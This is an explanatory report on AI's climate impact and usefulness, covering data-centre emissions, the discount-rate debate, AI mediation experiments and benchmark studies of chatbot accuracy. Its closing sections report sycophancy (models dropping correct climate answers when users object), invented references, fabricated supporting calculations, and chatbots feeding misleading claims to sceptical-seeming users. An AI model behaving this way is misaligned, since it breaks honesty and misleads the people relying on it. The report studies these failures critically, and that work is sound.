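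In 2025 the IEA put data centres' emissions at about 180 million tonnes a year. A 70% rise would bring them to about 300 million, less than 1% of the world's carbon dioxide emissions. In an update earlier in 2026, the IEA projected about 350 million tonnes in 2035. These figures cover everything data centres do, including storing files and streaming video. Stern and colleagues allow for an increase of 0.4 to 1.6 billion tonnes, partly because they assume growth continues at the same rate after 2030 and electricity gets no cleaner.

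On the IEA's numbers, AI's potential emissions cuts in 2035 are about four times the emissions from data centres, so achieving a quarter of those cuts would offset the data centres' emissions. But companies are already spending heavily on data centres, while the cuts depend on thousands of firms and building owners making changes that most have not started.

This comparison leaves out several effects. *The AI Climate Hoax* (Joshi, 2026) lists the emissions from making chips and concrete, the old coal plants that utilities keep open to meet new demand, and the oil and gas that companies extract with AI's help. Economic growth may matter more than any of these. The IEA estimates that an AI-driven boost to the economy could raise the world's energy demand by 1–4% in 2035. That might roughly cancel out the 3% that AI could save.

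AI's energy use is hard to forecast because efficiency and demand are both changing fast. According to the IEA, the energy needed for a given AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year. But people are moving to more demanding applications, including AI agents, which can use hundreds or thousands of times more energy per request than a simple text answer. New data centres also need grid connections, as do the electric cars and heat pumps that are meant to replace fossil fuels. *AI data center power demand will double by 2030* (Morales, 2026) reports that the IEA counts 93 large "AI factories" with a projected capacity of about 50 gigawatts, and power grids are struggling to keep up.

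### An audit of the claims

Ketan Joshi, an energy analyst, examined 154 written claims that AI reduces emissions. Of these, 26% cited published academic papers, 29% cited corporate publications and 36% cited no evidence. The rest cited media, campaign groups, institutions or unpublished papers. Six environmental and digital-rights organisations, including Beyond Fossil Fuels and Friends of the Earth US, commissioned and published the audit, according to Friends of the Earth's *Report Exposes Big Tech’s AI Climate Hoax* (2026).

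Some of the claims look weak when traced to their source. Google said that AI could cut global emissions by 5–10% by 2030. Joshi traced that number to a 2021 blog post by the consulting firm BCG, which had extrapolated it from its "experience with clients". Google also linked 6 million tonnes of avoided emissions to a tool that maps rooftops for solar panels, but Google's footnotes show that this was the total saving from the panels, many of which people might have installed anyway. Even the IEA's report relied on a construction firm's website for a claim that AI can cut waste of building materials by up to half.

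The audit also found that 97% of the claims were about what Joshi calls "traditional" AI, such as wind forecasts and image recognition. Only four claims were about general-purpose chatbots and similar tools, which account for much of the growth in energy use. Joshi argues that companies are using the benefits of traditional AI to excuse the harm from these general-purpose tools.

The audit shows that companies often publish climate claims without good evidence, but it doesn't show that the claims are false. Friends of the Earth describes 74% of them as "unproven", meaning only that they did not cite a published academic paper. The sample was also small, drawn from eight sources: four from Microsoft, two from the IEA, one from Google, and the paper by Stern and colleagues. Joshi left out the modelling behind the large estimates, so the audit can't show whether the IEA's 1.4 billion tonnes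 is realistic.

Microsoft's Amy Luers made the companies' case in *Nature* in 2025, before the audit came out. Luers cited the IEA and Stern and colleagues to argue that AI would bring a net benefit and speed up progress towards climate goals. Joshi's distinction between helpful and energy-hungry AI has become less clear since the audit's data collection ended in October 2025. For example, the agents that translated FESOM2 ran on general-purpose language models. That work helps climate science, although it has not yet cut any emissions.

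### The argument for relying on future AI

Some technology leaders expect future AI to do far more than any of these estimates assume. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote in his 2024 essay *The Intelligence Age* that triumphs such as "fixing the climate" would eventually become commonplace. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, said the same year that the world would miss its climate goals anyway, and that he would rather bet on AI solving the problem than hold AI back.

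Such AI may arrive soon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, expects AI that can replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development. Its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 gives a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. The researcher Ege Erdil expects a longer wait. In "AI researchers debate what we should do next", a debate Dwarkesh Patel published the same month, Erdil gave about a 20% chance that AI would improve itself beyond any human expert before 2029, and a median date of 2040 for full automation.

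People draw two separate conclusions from this. One is that we shouldn't slow AI down over its emissions. The other is that we can do less to cut emissions now, because AI will make cutting them much easier later.

Warming from carbon dioxide depends mostly on the total amount people have emitted, and the IPCC's best estimate is about 0.45 °C for every 1,000 billion tonnes. Data centres emitting 350 million tonnes a year for ten years would therefore add less than 0.002 °C, and even 1.6 billion tonnes a year over the same period would add about 0.007 °C. If AI has a reasonable chance of speeding up the move away from fossil fuels by even a year, the expected benefit outweighs its direct emissions, though power stations built for data centres may keep running for decades.

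The same calculation is a reason not to ease off on cutting emissions. The world emits about 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, so five years of unchanged emissions would add 200 billion tonnes and warm the world by about 0.09 °C, or 0.05 to 0.13 °C using the IPCC's likely range for the effect of carbon dioxide. In the *World Energy Outlook* scenario that returns warming to 1.5 °C by 2100, warming first reaches 1.7 °C, according to Evans (2026), in *IEA*. Another 0.09 °C would increase that 0.2 °C overshoot by nearly half.

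AI could make up for the delay if it let the world cut emissions faster afterwards. If the world started cutting now and emissions fell in a straight line to zero over 30 years, it would emit another 600 billion tonnes in total. If it waited, it would have to reach zero in less than 30 years once it started cutting to keep to the same total.

| Years of waiting | Emitted while waiting (billion tonnes) | Warming added while waiting | Years left to reach zero for the same total |
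|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 0.02 °C | 28 |
| 5 | 200 | 0.09 °C | 20 |
| 10 | 400 | 0.18 °C | 10 |
| 14 | 560 | 0.25 °C | 2 |

If AI arrives in 2027, waiting a year for it would do little harm. After a five-year wait, the world would have to cut emissions 50% faster than originally planned, which AI might make possible. After a 14-year wait, until Erdil's median date, the world would have to replace almost every fossil-fuelled power station, car and furnace in two years, or remove carbon dioxide from the air on a huge scale. Since nobody knows which forecast is right, delaying emissions cuts is unwise unless you are very confident in the early dates.

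Waiting makes more sense for some technologies than for others. If a way of making clean steel is very expensive today and AI might halve its cost in five years, a government could reasonably fund research and a few trial plants before replacing every furnace. There is much less reason to wait for cheaper solar panels, because solar power often costs less than the alternatives already. Evans reports that the IEA thinks carbon dioxide emissions may have peaked in 2025, but that the world is still heading for at least 2.4 °C of warming this century.

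### Would better AI remove the bottlenecks?

Even if AI soon matches the best researchers, research may not be what is slowing progress on emissions. Kapoor and colleagues think AI will transform society, but at a pace that depends more on how fast people and organisations change than on how capable AI becomes. In medicine, for example, they say AI may well find drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years.

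The energy transition seems to have the same problem. The Energy Transitions Commission's *Energy Transition Monitor 2026* (2026) calls the transition "a speed and delivery challenge, not a technology challenge". In many regions most new energy infrastructure is already clean, and the harder task is closing old plants, especially coal power stations in Asia. Some obstacles are political. Evans reports that countries at the COP31 climate talks in November 2026 failed to adopt a goal of 35% electrification by 2035. Even with better batteries, countries would be tempted to leave emissions cuts to others.

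New technology still matters, especially later on. Stern and colleagues cite IEA work in which technologies that are still prototypes or demonstrations provide a large share of the cuts needed to reach net zero by 2050. But faster research shortens only part of the process. Suppose a new technology needs five years of research, five years of testing and permits, and ten years to build at scale. If AI makes the research ten times faster, the total falls from 20 years to 15.5. If AI, or better rules, also makes the other two stages twice as fast, the total falls to 8 years. In this example, doubling the speed of testing, permitting and building saves more time than making research ten times faster.

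Kapoor and colleagues argue that once drug testing is identified as a bottleneck, the next step is to ask whether it could be faster, for instance by doing more of it in computer simulations and by rethinking how regulators work. Energy has bottlenecks too, and AI may help ease some of them. Investors charge more to fund a solar farm in a country where they have little information about risk, and Stern and colleagues suggest that AI could reduce that cost by pooling data on how earlier projects turned out. Better management of existing power lines can make up for some of the delay in building new ones. The IEA expects AI-enabled robots and automation to play a growing part in industry.

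AI is likely to help most where the delay comes from a shortage of information or skilled labour, such as a backlog of grid studies or permit applications. It can do less about a shortage of gas turbines or transformers until someone builds more factories, and less still about a coal plant whose owner and workers want it to stay open. A government can start to clear permit backlogs and extend the grid now, which would speed up the use of today's solar panels and batteries and of anything AI invents later.

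## Settling disputes over values and burden-sharing

When a government cuts emissions, most of the benefit goes to other countries and to people who haven't been born yet, whereas it gets most of the benefit of clearing a permit backlog itself. So even governments that agree completely on the science have a reason to hold back on cuts. They can also disagree about what is fair, including how much people today owe to people in 2100.

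### Free-riding among ten countries

Suppose ten identical countries can each cut their emissions or carry on as before. A cut costs the country making it 10 and brings a benefit of 2 to each of the ten, including itself. The group gains 20 for a cost of 10, so every cut is worth making. But the country that pays for it gets back only 2, so it loses 8.

| Other countries that cut | Your result if you cut | Your result if you don't |
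|---|---|---|
| 0 | −8 | 0 |
| 5 | 2 | 10 |
| 9 | 10 | 18 |

A country is better off by 8 if it doesn't cut, whatever the others do. If all ten reason this way, each ends up with 0 instead of the 10 it could have had. Economists call it *free-riding* when someone enjoys a shared benefit while leaving others to pay for it.

Every country in this game knows the costs and benefits exactly, and a perfectly reliable AI advising one of them would confirm that cutting loses 8. Cheaper technology would help, but a country acting alone would gain only once the cost of a cut fell below 2. If AI halved the cost to 5, that country would still lose 3.

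People are less selfish than the countries in this game, and better information sometimes makes them more cooperative. *Climate Change, Intergenerational Fairness, and the Promises and Pitfalls of Artificial Intelligence* (Hauser, 2025) describes an American experiment in which people received $450 and gave, on average, half of it to a charity fighting climate change. They thought 51% of the other participants were willing to fight climate change, but the true figure was 62%. Telling them the true figure raised their donations.

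### What AI advice can change

AI could make it harder to cheat on an agreement. Suppose the ten countries agree to cut and to penalise any country that doesn't. A country that cheats saves 8, so the penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught has to exceed 8. If inspectors catch half of the cheats, the penalty must be above 16. If AI analysis of satellite images raises the share caught to 90%, a penalty of 9 is enough. Governments are more likely to accept a small penalty than a large one.

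AI could also help design the treaty. In this game, a group of countries that cut together gains overall once it has six members, because each then receives 12 and pays 10. If a treaty takes effect with six signatures, the sixth country gains by joining, but a seventh would pay 10 to gain only another 2. The six members end up with 2 each and the four outsiders with 12 each. To get the outsiders to join, the members could put a tariff on their goods that costs each of them more than 8. This is roughly the "climate club" that the economist William Nordhaus proposed in 2015. Real countries differ in size, trade and energy supply, so finding a tariff that works without starting a trade war is a large calculation of the kind computers are good at.

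Countries can also pay each other to cut emissions. If nine countries each pay the tenth country 1 unit to make a cut, all ten end up 1 unit better off. AI might help by estimating the cost of the cut, since the country receiving the money has an incentive to exaggerate it. But each of the nine would do even better by leaving the other eight to pay, so countries still have an incentive to free-ride, now on the payments instead of the cuts.

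In experiments, AI has increased cooperation more by designing rules than by joining as a player. Hauser's review found no study in which adding AI players raised cooperation substantially above the level people reached on their own. But when Koster and colleagues had an AI system design the rules for sharing a common resource, people cooperated more than they did under the standard human-designed rules. The system practised on simulated players before the researchers tried its rules on real ones. It learned to reward people in proportion to their contributions when the resource was scarce, and to share more equally when it was plentiful.

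Other researchers have applied a similar method to climate talks. The Stockholm Resilience Centre describes AI for Global Climate Cooperation, a project in which simulated countries learn to pursue their own welfare while another learning system searches for a negotiation procedure that leads them to good results. The Centre warns that such simulations are expensive to run and that their learned behaviour is hard to interpret.

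These results are hard to apply mainly because the experimenter enforces the rules. Laboratory participants can't leave the game and keep its benefits, but a country can leave a climate treaty and still benefit from other countries' emissions cuts. AI can identify which penalty would work, but governments still have to agree to impose it.

Future generations add a further difficulty. Countries that deal with each other every year can cooperate on condition that the others do too, but, as Hauser points out, people in 2100 can't return a favour to people who died before they were born. How much to do for future generations depends on how much people today think their welfare should count.

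### The value judgement inside a discount rate

Economists usually express that judgement through the yearly discount rate they apply to future losses. A standard way to set it comes from the British mathematician Frank Ramsey, who published the underlying theory in 1928:

r = δ + ηg

Here *r* is the discount rate and *g* is the growth rate of consumption per person. The rate of pure time preference, δ (delta), is how much less a person's wellbeing counts for each year it lies in the future, only because it comes later. The term η (eta) measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If η is 1, a dollar is worth half as much to someone twice as rich, and if η is 2, a quarter as much. So ηg is the part of the discount rate that comes from expecting future people to be richer than we are.

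The *Stern Review* of 2006, which the British government commissioned from Nicholas Stern, put different numbers into this formula than Nordhaus's 2007 model of the economy and the climate did.

| | Stern Review | Nordhaus |
|---|---|---|
| Pure time preference (δ) | 0.1% | 1.5% |
| Value lost as people get richer (η) | 1 | 2 |
| Growth (g) | 1.3% | 2% |
| Discount rate (r) | 1.4% | 5.5% |
| What a loss of $100 billion in 100 years counts as today | $25 billion | $0.5 billion |

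The same future loss counts about fifty times as much under Stern's discount rate as under Nordhaus's, which is a large part of why Stern called for deep cuts at once and Nordhaus for a gradual start. Of the inputs to the discount rate, only the growth rate is an ordinary forecast, and it explains little of the gap between the two rates. If Stern had used Nordhaus's growth rate and changed nothing else, his discount rate would have risen from 1.4% to 2.1%.

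The rest comes from δ and η. Stern argued that a person's wellbeing matters equally whenever they live, and set δ just above zero to allow for the chance that humanity dies out. Nordhaus chose values that matched the returns people actually earn on investments. If money invested elsewhere grows at 5.5% a year, a climate project that returns 2% leaves future people poorer than they could have been. One reply is that nobody will put the money in a fund for the people whom climate change will harm. Another is that market returns reflect only the preferences of people alive today.

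Surveys of economists show a wide spread of discount rates with a fairly clear centre. Martin Weitzman asked more than 2,000 economists for a rate and reported in 2001 an average of about 4%, with a standard deviation of about 3 percentage points. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman, Groom and Nesje, 2018) surveyed about 200 specialists, whose recommended rates for long-term projects ran from 0 to 10%. The median was 2%, which more than three-quarters found acceptable. Nearly all were comfortable with some rate between 1% and 3%, but even within that range, the present value of the $100 billion loss varies from $37 billion to $5 billion.

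An AI system that answers with one number takes a side, whether or not its user notices. In 2023 the US Environmental Protection Agency estimated that a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 does $120, $190 or $340 of damage, using discount rates of 2.5%, 2% and 1.5% respectively. A chatbot that puts the damage at $190 has used the 2% rate. That may be reasonable, since 2% is also the economists' median, but a majority view among economists can't settle what one generation owes another. Language models may also have discount rates of their own. *ESG Beliefs of Large Language Models* (2026) cites work by Zarifhonarvar and Ganji in which models showed coherent time preferences that differed from those of human subjects.

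A better answer would give the result for several discount rates and what someone would have to believe to choose each one. It could also show when the choice of rate makes no difference. Spending $3 billion now to prevent the $100 billion loss is worthwhile at 1.4%, 2% or 3%, but not at 5.5%. If the same protection costs $0.3 billion, it is worthwhile at all four rates, so Stern and Nordhaus would both support it.

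### What AI proposes when nobody states their values

Value judgements are harder to spot in written proposals, which have no formula to inspect. In UBC Magazine's *Is artificial intelligence bad for the environment?*, Hamish van der Ven of the University of British Columbia describes asking four chatbots the same questions about nine environmental problems, covering their causes, consequences and solutions. The chatbots tended to recommend modest changes, such as more use of sustainable technology and better public education. They avoided radical ideas such as giving up on endless economic growth. They were much more likely to blame governments than businesses or investors.

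Van der Ven considers these proposals far too slow for the problems they address, but someone who expects radical change to fail, or to hurt the poor, might call them sensible. The study therefore shows that the chatbots lean towards small changes, but not that small changes are wrong. It was published in 2025 and tested models that are now well out of date. A more recent paper, *Greener Than Humans?* (2026), still warns that models that look green "on paper" might not be able to recommend transformative strategies, such as those that address global justice.

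Other studies find different leanings. *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* (2025) reports that chatbots' policy recommendations for the United States were mostly left-leaning, although another language model judged them. This is compatible with van der Ven's result, because a proposal can be both left-leaning and modest. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) had GPT, Claude, DeepSeek and Grok divide up social budgets for Spain and Germany, and found a similar pattern across models and countries. It attributes this to the training data, which covers housing and youth unemployment far more than pensions and health spending. If so, comparing several chatbots' answers won't necessarily reveal the bias.

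A user can partly avoid this by asking AI for the strongest plan that a supporter of degrowth, a trade unionist and a finance minister would each propose. But people still have to choose between the plans, and some researchers think AI can help with that too.

### The Habermas Machine

The best-known attempt comes mainly from researchers at Google DeepMind. In *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* (*Science*, 2024), Tessler, Bakker and colleagues tested an AI mediator on 5,734 people in the UK. They named it the Habermas Machine after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who argued that people who reason together under ideal conditions will come to agree.

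Groups of about five people discussed questions such as whether to lower the voting age to 16, but never spoke to each other directly. Each person privately wrote a short opinion. One language model drafted many possible group statements, and a second predicted how each member would rank them. The system combined the predicted rankings like votes in an election and showed the group the leading statements. The members ranked these themselves and wrote criticisms of the winner. The system used the criticisms to write a new set of statements, and the members voted again.

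To compare the AI with people, the researchers made one member of each of 75 other groups the mediator and offered them a bonus for every statement the group preferred. Participants chose the AI's statement 56% of the time and the human's 44%. The AI's statements were slightly longer, but people still agreed with them more after the researchers adjusted for length. The human mediators had some training but weren't professionals, so the result doesn't show that the AI would do better than an experienced diplomat.

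The discussions also brought people's views closer together. Agreement, measured as the gap between the percentages of a group on each side of a question, rose by about eight points. In a group of five, one person changing sides moves the gap by 40 points, so the average effect was like one person switching in every fifth discussion. Agreement didn't change in other groups, whose members only read and rated each other's opinions. But views converged by a similar amount in the rounds that a human mediator won. The benefit may therefore come from having any good mediator who consults people privately, and AI may make such mediation cheap and fast.

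A mediator could also create agreement by ignoring the minority. Tessler and colleagues found that the first statements gave minority opinions a weight of 29%, equal to the minority's average share of the group. After the criticisms, the weight rose to 36%.

The last test was a virtual citizens' assembly of 200 people chosen to represent the UK population, with climate change among its nine topics. Support for reaching net zero emissions rose from 75% to 80%, although the statistical evidence for the increase was weak. Views on Brexit didn't change. The assembly had no expert witnesses, and the machine doesn't check facts, so a group that starts out misinformed may agree on something false.

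### Later tests and criticism

Another Google DeepMind team got less encouraging results from a different kind of AI mediator. Parisi, Thain and colleagues (2026), in *Real-Time Group Dynamics with LLM Facilitation*, asked 879 people in groups of three to divide real money, $7,200 in all, among nine charities. The groups talked in five-minute live text chats, most of them facilitated by an ordinary language model. The facilitators didn't significantly increase agreement, but they shifted the share going to some charities by up to 5.5 percentage points. Participants still preferred having a facilitator, mainly because they thought it made the discussion more inclusive, although measures of participation showed no improvement.

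This study shows that people's approval is poor evidence that a mediator is neutral. It was not a replication of the Habermas Machine, which Tessler and colleagues had trained specially for the task and which gave people time to write. Tessler and colleagues also checked whether slanted statements explained the changes in people's views in their own assembly, and found no sign that they did.

AI may do more good before a discussion starts. In an experiment with 1,173 Americans, reported in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (Revel, 2026), some participants first thought through their views with a chatbot that asked questions without pushing a position. Their groups then had better discussions than groups that hadn't reflected or had reflected without help. The improvement was modest, about 0.3 standard deviations, but largest in groups that disagreed.

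Organisers have begun to try AI in assemblies on climate and energy. A Finnish pilot assembly on energy consumption in winter 2025 tested it for writing questions to experts and editing the final statement. *AI-Assisted Mini Publics on Local Climate Action* (Spaiser, Onyonka and Hornsby, 2026) describes two small meetings of residents in Kirklees, in northern England, in April 2026. Only one had an AI assistant with knowledge of the area. With only one meeting of each kind, any difference between them could come from who happened to attend.

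*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) reports Volpe's argument that a system built to maximise consensus may conflict with deliberation as Habermas understood it, in which people reach their own conclusions by talking freely. It also cites *Why AI Technosolutionism Harms Democracy and Deliberation* (Oleart and Palomo Hernández, 2025), which argues that faith in technical solutions takes the politics out of political questions. Tessler and colleagues reply that a group statement can record disagreement as well as a shared view. That answers part of the objection, but the system still selects the statements it predicts people will endorse, and a vague one may win because nobody objects to it.

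### From volunteers to governments

Participants in these experiments had little to lose, whereas a government that depends on oil revenue could lose a great deal from a treaty that phases out oil, and no statement written for volunteers can bind it. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026) accept much of this in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?* They call the use of AI mediation between countries speculative, don't intend its output to be binding, and ask whether people would take part in good faith once real political stakes were involved.

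Governments might well misstate their views. Suppose three countries want emissions cuts of 20%, 40% and 60%, and a mediator proposes the average, 40%. If the first country pretends to want no cut, the proposal falls to 33%. The Habermas Machine uses rankings instead of averages, which makes it harder to gain by exaggerating how strongly you feel. But it still depends on people giving their honest opinions, and Tessler and colleagues say participants may learn to manipulate it with practice.

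An AI mediator couldn't bind states to an agreement, but human mediators can't either, and they are still useful. At Camp David in 1978, American mediators drafted an agreement between Egypt and Israel, took criticisms from each side separately and revised it. In *Getting to Yes*, Roger Fisher and William Ury count 23 drafts in 13 days. This procedure, much like the Habermas Machine's, helped to find a deal that both governments preferred to no deal. Egypt got the Sinai peninsula back, and Israel got limits on the forces Egypt could keep there. An AI mediator could search many more combinations of emissions targets, payments and deadlines for one that every government would rather sign than reject.

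That reply works only where such a deal exists. In the ten-country game, all ten gain if everyone cuts, so there is a deal for a mediator to find. A country whose cuts would cost much more might need compensation to gain at all. The United States could offer Egypt and Israel large amounts of aid, but an AI mediator has no money of its own. It also cannot make a government that signs the treaty carry out its cuts.

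Mediation among citizens could still influence governments indirectly, by showing them what voters would accept. Hauser cites a UN survey of 73,000 people worldwide in which 80% wanted stronger climate action from their governments. It is less clear how many would accept the cost. A citizens' assembly could test that by telling members how specific policy packages would affect energy bills and taxes and asking them to choose between them, instead of asking whether they support net zero.

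## How accurately AI answers climate questions today

The best language models answer about nine in ten basic climate science questions correctly. They are worse at judging evidence, and a recent study found them no better than chance at working out how two policies combine. They also often abandon a correct answer when a user objects.

University College London (UCL) and UNESCO, the UN's education and science agency, presented the study *Can We Trust AI on Climate?* at COP31 in November 2026. The researchers tested up to 33 language models on nine sets of climate and environmental questions, two of which they developed themselves.

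### Facts, evidence and policies

Global Issues' *AI gets climate science right* (2026) reports that the models did worse on tasks that needed more reasoning. The sample questions in this table are only illustrations.

| Task | Sample question | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Recall a textbook fact | Which of the gases that people emit causes the most warming? | 88–96% (best models) |
| Judge evidence | Claim: sea-level rise is speeding up. Evidence: the sea rose by about 2 mm a year in the early 1990s and more than 4 mm a year recently. Does the evidence support the claim or contradict it? | 71–77% (best models) |
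| Combine two policies | Would a carbon tax and a solar subsidy together achieve more than, less than or the same as their separate effects added up? | 33.8% (average of models) |

The table somewhat exaggerates the drop, because the last score is an average across models while the other two are for the best models. But guessing among the three possible answers would score 33.3%. *AI models abandon climate facts at the first sign of user push-back* (Das, 2026) reports that the models did relatively well on the effects of single policies but poorly on combinations of policies.

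The effect of combined policies is hard to estimate because one policy can change how much another saves. Suppose a country emits 140 million tonnes of carbon dioxide a year, 100 million from power stations and 40 million from cars. Halving the emissions from each unit of electricity saves 50 million tonnes. Switching every car to electricity without cleaning up the power stations removes 40 million tonnes but adds 30 million, so it saves 10 million. If the country does both, the power stations emit 65 million tonnes, half of 130 million, and the cars emit nothing. The total saving is 75 million tonnes, 15 million more than the sum of the separate savings.

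If the electric cars are replaced with better insulation that cuts electricity use by 20%, the insulation saves 20 million tonnes on its own. Combined with the cleaner electricity, the total saving is 60 million tonnes, which is 10 million less than the sum of the separate savings, because each unit of electricity saved was already cleaner. Someone who knows only that all three policies cut emissions can't tell which pair saves more than the sum of its separate effects and which saves less.

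The researchers checked the models' answers to 656 policy questions against En-ROADS, a free online simulator that estimates how policies affect energy, emissions and warming. En-ROADS is a simplified model and may be wrong about some combinations, but it would have to be wrong about a great many to explain a score this low. An AI agent that can run En-ROADS might do far better than a language model that has to reason the answer out, if the agent sets up the two policies correctly.

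Models may be relying on what sounds plausible. *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) tested language models on 40 real policy evaluations from economics and social science, some of which had found the opposite of what most people would expect. The models were 79.6% accurate overall but failed badly on the counter-intuitive cases. Advice would be most useful in those cases, because policymakers need less help when the obvious conclusion is correct.

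### The language gap

The UNESCO researchers tested five of the models in 13 languages. Average accuracy was 88.6% in English and similar in Spanish, French and Portuguese. It fell to 83.6% in Hindi and Bengali, 81.4% in Urdu and 78.3% in Swahili. At these rates, someone asking in Swahili gets nearly twice as many wrong answers as someone asking in English.

Kitson (2026) reports in *UNESCO study finds AI models abandon climate science when challenged* that a multilingual model's performance in each language depends on how much good training text exists in that language. The model doesn't necessarily work out an answer in one language and then translate it. Many speakers of the lower-scoring languages live in South Asia and East Africa, where people are especially vulnerable to climate change.

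### Long answers and invented references

*CLINB* (Huebscher, Mach and colleagues, 2025) tested longer answers to questions that people had typed into ChatClimate, a chatbot about climate change. This is closer to how most people use chatbots than a multiple-choice test is. The test used roughly 30 questions on each of six topics, from extreme weather to climate finance. Nearly a third of the questions were on matters that researchers still debate.

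The team, led from Google DeepMind, needed a way to mark answers of up to 500 words. It recruited 40 experts, mostly PhD students and postdocs, and 17 volunteers from a group that explains IPCC reports to the public. They wrote answers with help from the AI model Gemini 2.5 Flash, then compared pairs of one another's answers. A stronger model turned those comparisons into a marking guide for each question, and six senior academics corrected the guides. An AI judge then used the guides to choose the better of two answers.

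The AI judge ranked GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 highest, above the best answers that people had written with AI help. Its ratings imply that GPT-5 would beat the human-and-AI answer about 75% of the time, whereas the experts' ratings imply that the human-and-AI answer would win about 65% of the time. The senior academics then re-marked 72 of the disputed comparisons and mostly agreed with the AI judge. Huebscher and colleagues suspect that the experts had grown used to Gemini's style and marked down GPT-5 for its terse, mathematical prose.

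Both human and AI judges rated Claude Opus 4.1's answers above those people wrote with AI help, so the finding that the best models write very good answers doesn't rest on an AI judge alone. The paper describes the models' knowledge as "PhD-level", but it is less clear how much expertise that implies, because the people in the comparison were editing drafts from a weaker model. The experts also put less work into editing than the volunteers did, and rated the volunteers' answers above their own.

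The references were much worse than the prose. Models invented between 10% and 25% of them, giving web addresses that did not exist. OpenAI's o3 was at the top of that range. If each reference has a 10% chance of being invented, an answer with six references has a 47% chance of including at least one invented reference. At 25%, that chance rises to 82%. When the researchers also required images, models invented 50–80% of the image links.

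These models couldn't search the web, so they produced addresses from memory. A model that can search should be less likely to invent them, and Huebscher and colleagues plan to test such models next. Their figures count only addresses that lead nowhere, so they miss citations to real papers that don't support the sentence citing them.

### What happens when a user disagrees

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to agree with its user at the expense of accuracy. The UNESCO researchers tested 15 models for it by challenging their correct answers. The researchers first disagreed, then claimed to be experts, and then offered invented evidence. Every model abandoned some correct answers, and some eventually agreed that carbon dioxide is not the main driver of climate change.

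*AI models are easy to pressure into giving false climate information* (Heath, 2026) reports that accuracy fell by 31 to 35 percentage points when models' answers were repeatedly challenged. A model that started at around 90% would therefore still have been right more than half the time after all the challenges. About eight in ten of the answers that changed did so at the first challenge. Together, these figures suggest that a single mild objection overturned roughly a quarter of the correct answers. Some news reports misstated the eight-in-ten figure as a share of all answers, or of all models.

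Changing an answer in response to good evidence is reasonable, and a model that never did so would be useless to a scientist with new data. So when a model gives way to convincing fake evidence, the failure is partly that it didn't spot the fake. That explanation doesn't apply when a model gives way to "I don't think that's right", because the user has offered no evidence.

The eight-in-ten figure doesn't show that plain disagreement is better than invented evidence at changing models' answers, because the first challenge overturned the easiest answers and later challenges were tried only on those that remained. To compare the two, researchers have to try each on a fresh set of answers.

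In *EcoEval*, Lechtenbörger, Pataranutaporn and Maes asked models from 2025 factual questions with numerical answers, such as the average concentration of carbon dioxide in the air in 2024, and then had a simulated user dispute the response. The models gave in 8.3% of the time when the user just said the answer wasn't true, and 22.8% of the time when the user claimed to have read that the answer was twice the correct figure.

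Plausible errors also misled models more often than obvious ones. In another version of the test, the user mentioned a wrong belief while asking the question. Models went along with it 32% of the time when the user's number was half the true one, but only 11% of the time when it had the wrong sign. On 20 simple yes-or-no questions, a user's wrong belief made almost no difference.

Some models agreed with wrong answers and also made up support for them. Llama 4 Scout correctly said that the oceans had absorbed about 93% of the heat the planet gained between 1971 and 2010. When told that the answer was 180, it invented a calculation to arrive at 180%, which is impossible.

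EcoEval is small, with 180 replies for each kind of challenge, and another language model graded them. Lechtenbörger and colleagues used the models through their developer interfaces with search switched off, and noticed that the ordinary chat versions answered slightly differently. The study is therefore stronger evidence that the type of challenge matters than it is of how often today's chatbots give in. EcoEval also tested requests to invent climate data or build a false story on a common myth, and Claude 4 Sonnet was the only model to refuse more than half of them.

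### Does giving the model the evidence help?

An obvious remedy is to give the model the relevant scientific text. *Evaluating Evidence Grounding Under User Pressure in Instruction-Tuned Language Models* (Koneru, Joe and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 770 claims from the US National Climate Assessment, an official review of how climate change affects the country. The assessment gives each claim a confidence rating of low, medium, high or very high, and the models had to identify that rating.

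The researchers varied how much of the assessment's text the model saw and whether the user pushed for a wrong rating. One model, Mistral-7B, gave these results:

| What the model saw | User's behaviour | Correct ratings |
|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | Neutral | 52.9% |
| The claim alone | Says leading scientists disagree | 4.3% |
| Claim and supporting evidence | Says leading scientists disagree | 38.1% |
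| Claim, evidence and research gaps | Says leading scientists disagree | 35.8% |
| All of these, plus the authors' explanation of their confidence | Says leading scientists disagree | 58.6% |

The evidence helped this model a lot, but even with the authors' own explanation, it gave the wrong rating four times in ten. Other models had different weaknesses. Llama-3.1-8B was largely unaffected by the imaginary scientists, but its accuracy fell from 31.8% to 14.7% when the user merely asked whether it was sure.

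In some model families, adding the section on research gaps made sycophancy worse. This matters for climate science because an honest summary nearly always includes what researchers don't yet know. A user who wants to dispute a finding can cite those gaps, and a sycophantic model may accept them as a reason to agree.

Koneru and colleagues tested 19 models small enough to run on their own computers, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence about the leading chatbots. The conflict they describe between following evidence and agreeing with users is more general, because developers train models partly on what users like, and users tend to like agreement. They conclude that giving a model evidence does not guarantee that it will keep to it unless developers also train it to do so.

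### Answers that depend on who is asking

A model can also adapt its answers to a user who hasn't disagreed with anything. In December 2025 the campaign group Global Witness published a test in which researchers posed as two users, one who seemed to accept mainstream science and one who seemed to distrust it. Grok gave the second user false claims and climate conspiracy theories, according to The Nerve's *'A solid line-up of truth-tellers'* (2025). ChatGPT also shared misleading claims, but added a warning when it recommended climate sceptics or deniers. Meta's chatbot made similar recommendations to both users, as Common Dreams (2025) reports.

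A test with two invented users is enough to show that a chatbot's answer can depend on who seems to be asking, but not how often this happens to real people or which chatbot is worst. The test adds something the larger studies lack, because a score averaged over neutral questions would miss this problem, and the people who get the worst answers may be the least likely to check them.

Some personalisation is harmless, since a farmer and a banker who ask about drought probably want different examples. Global Witness accepts this and says chatbots should be able to give people relevant information without endorsing misleading claims.

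### Would newer models do better?

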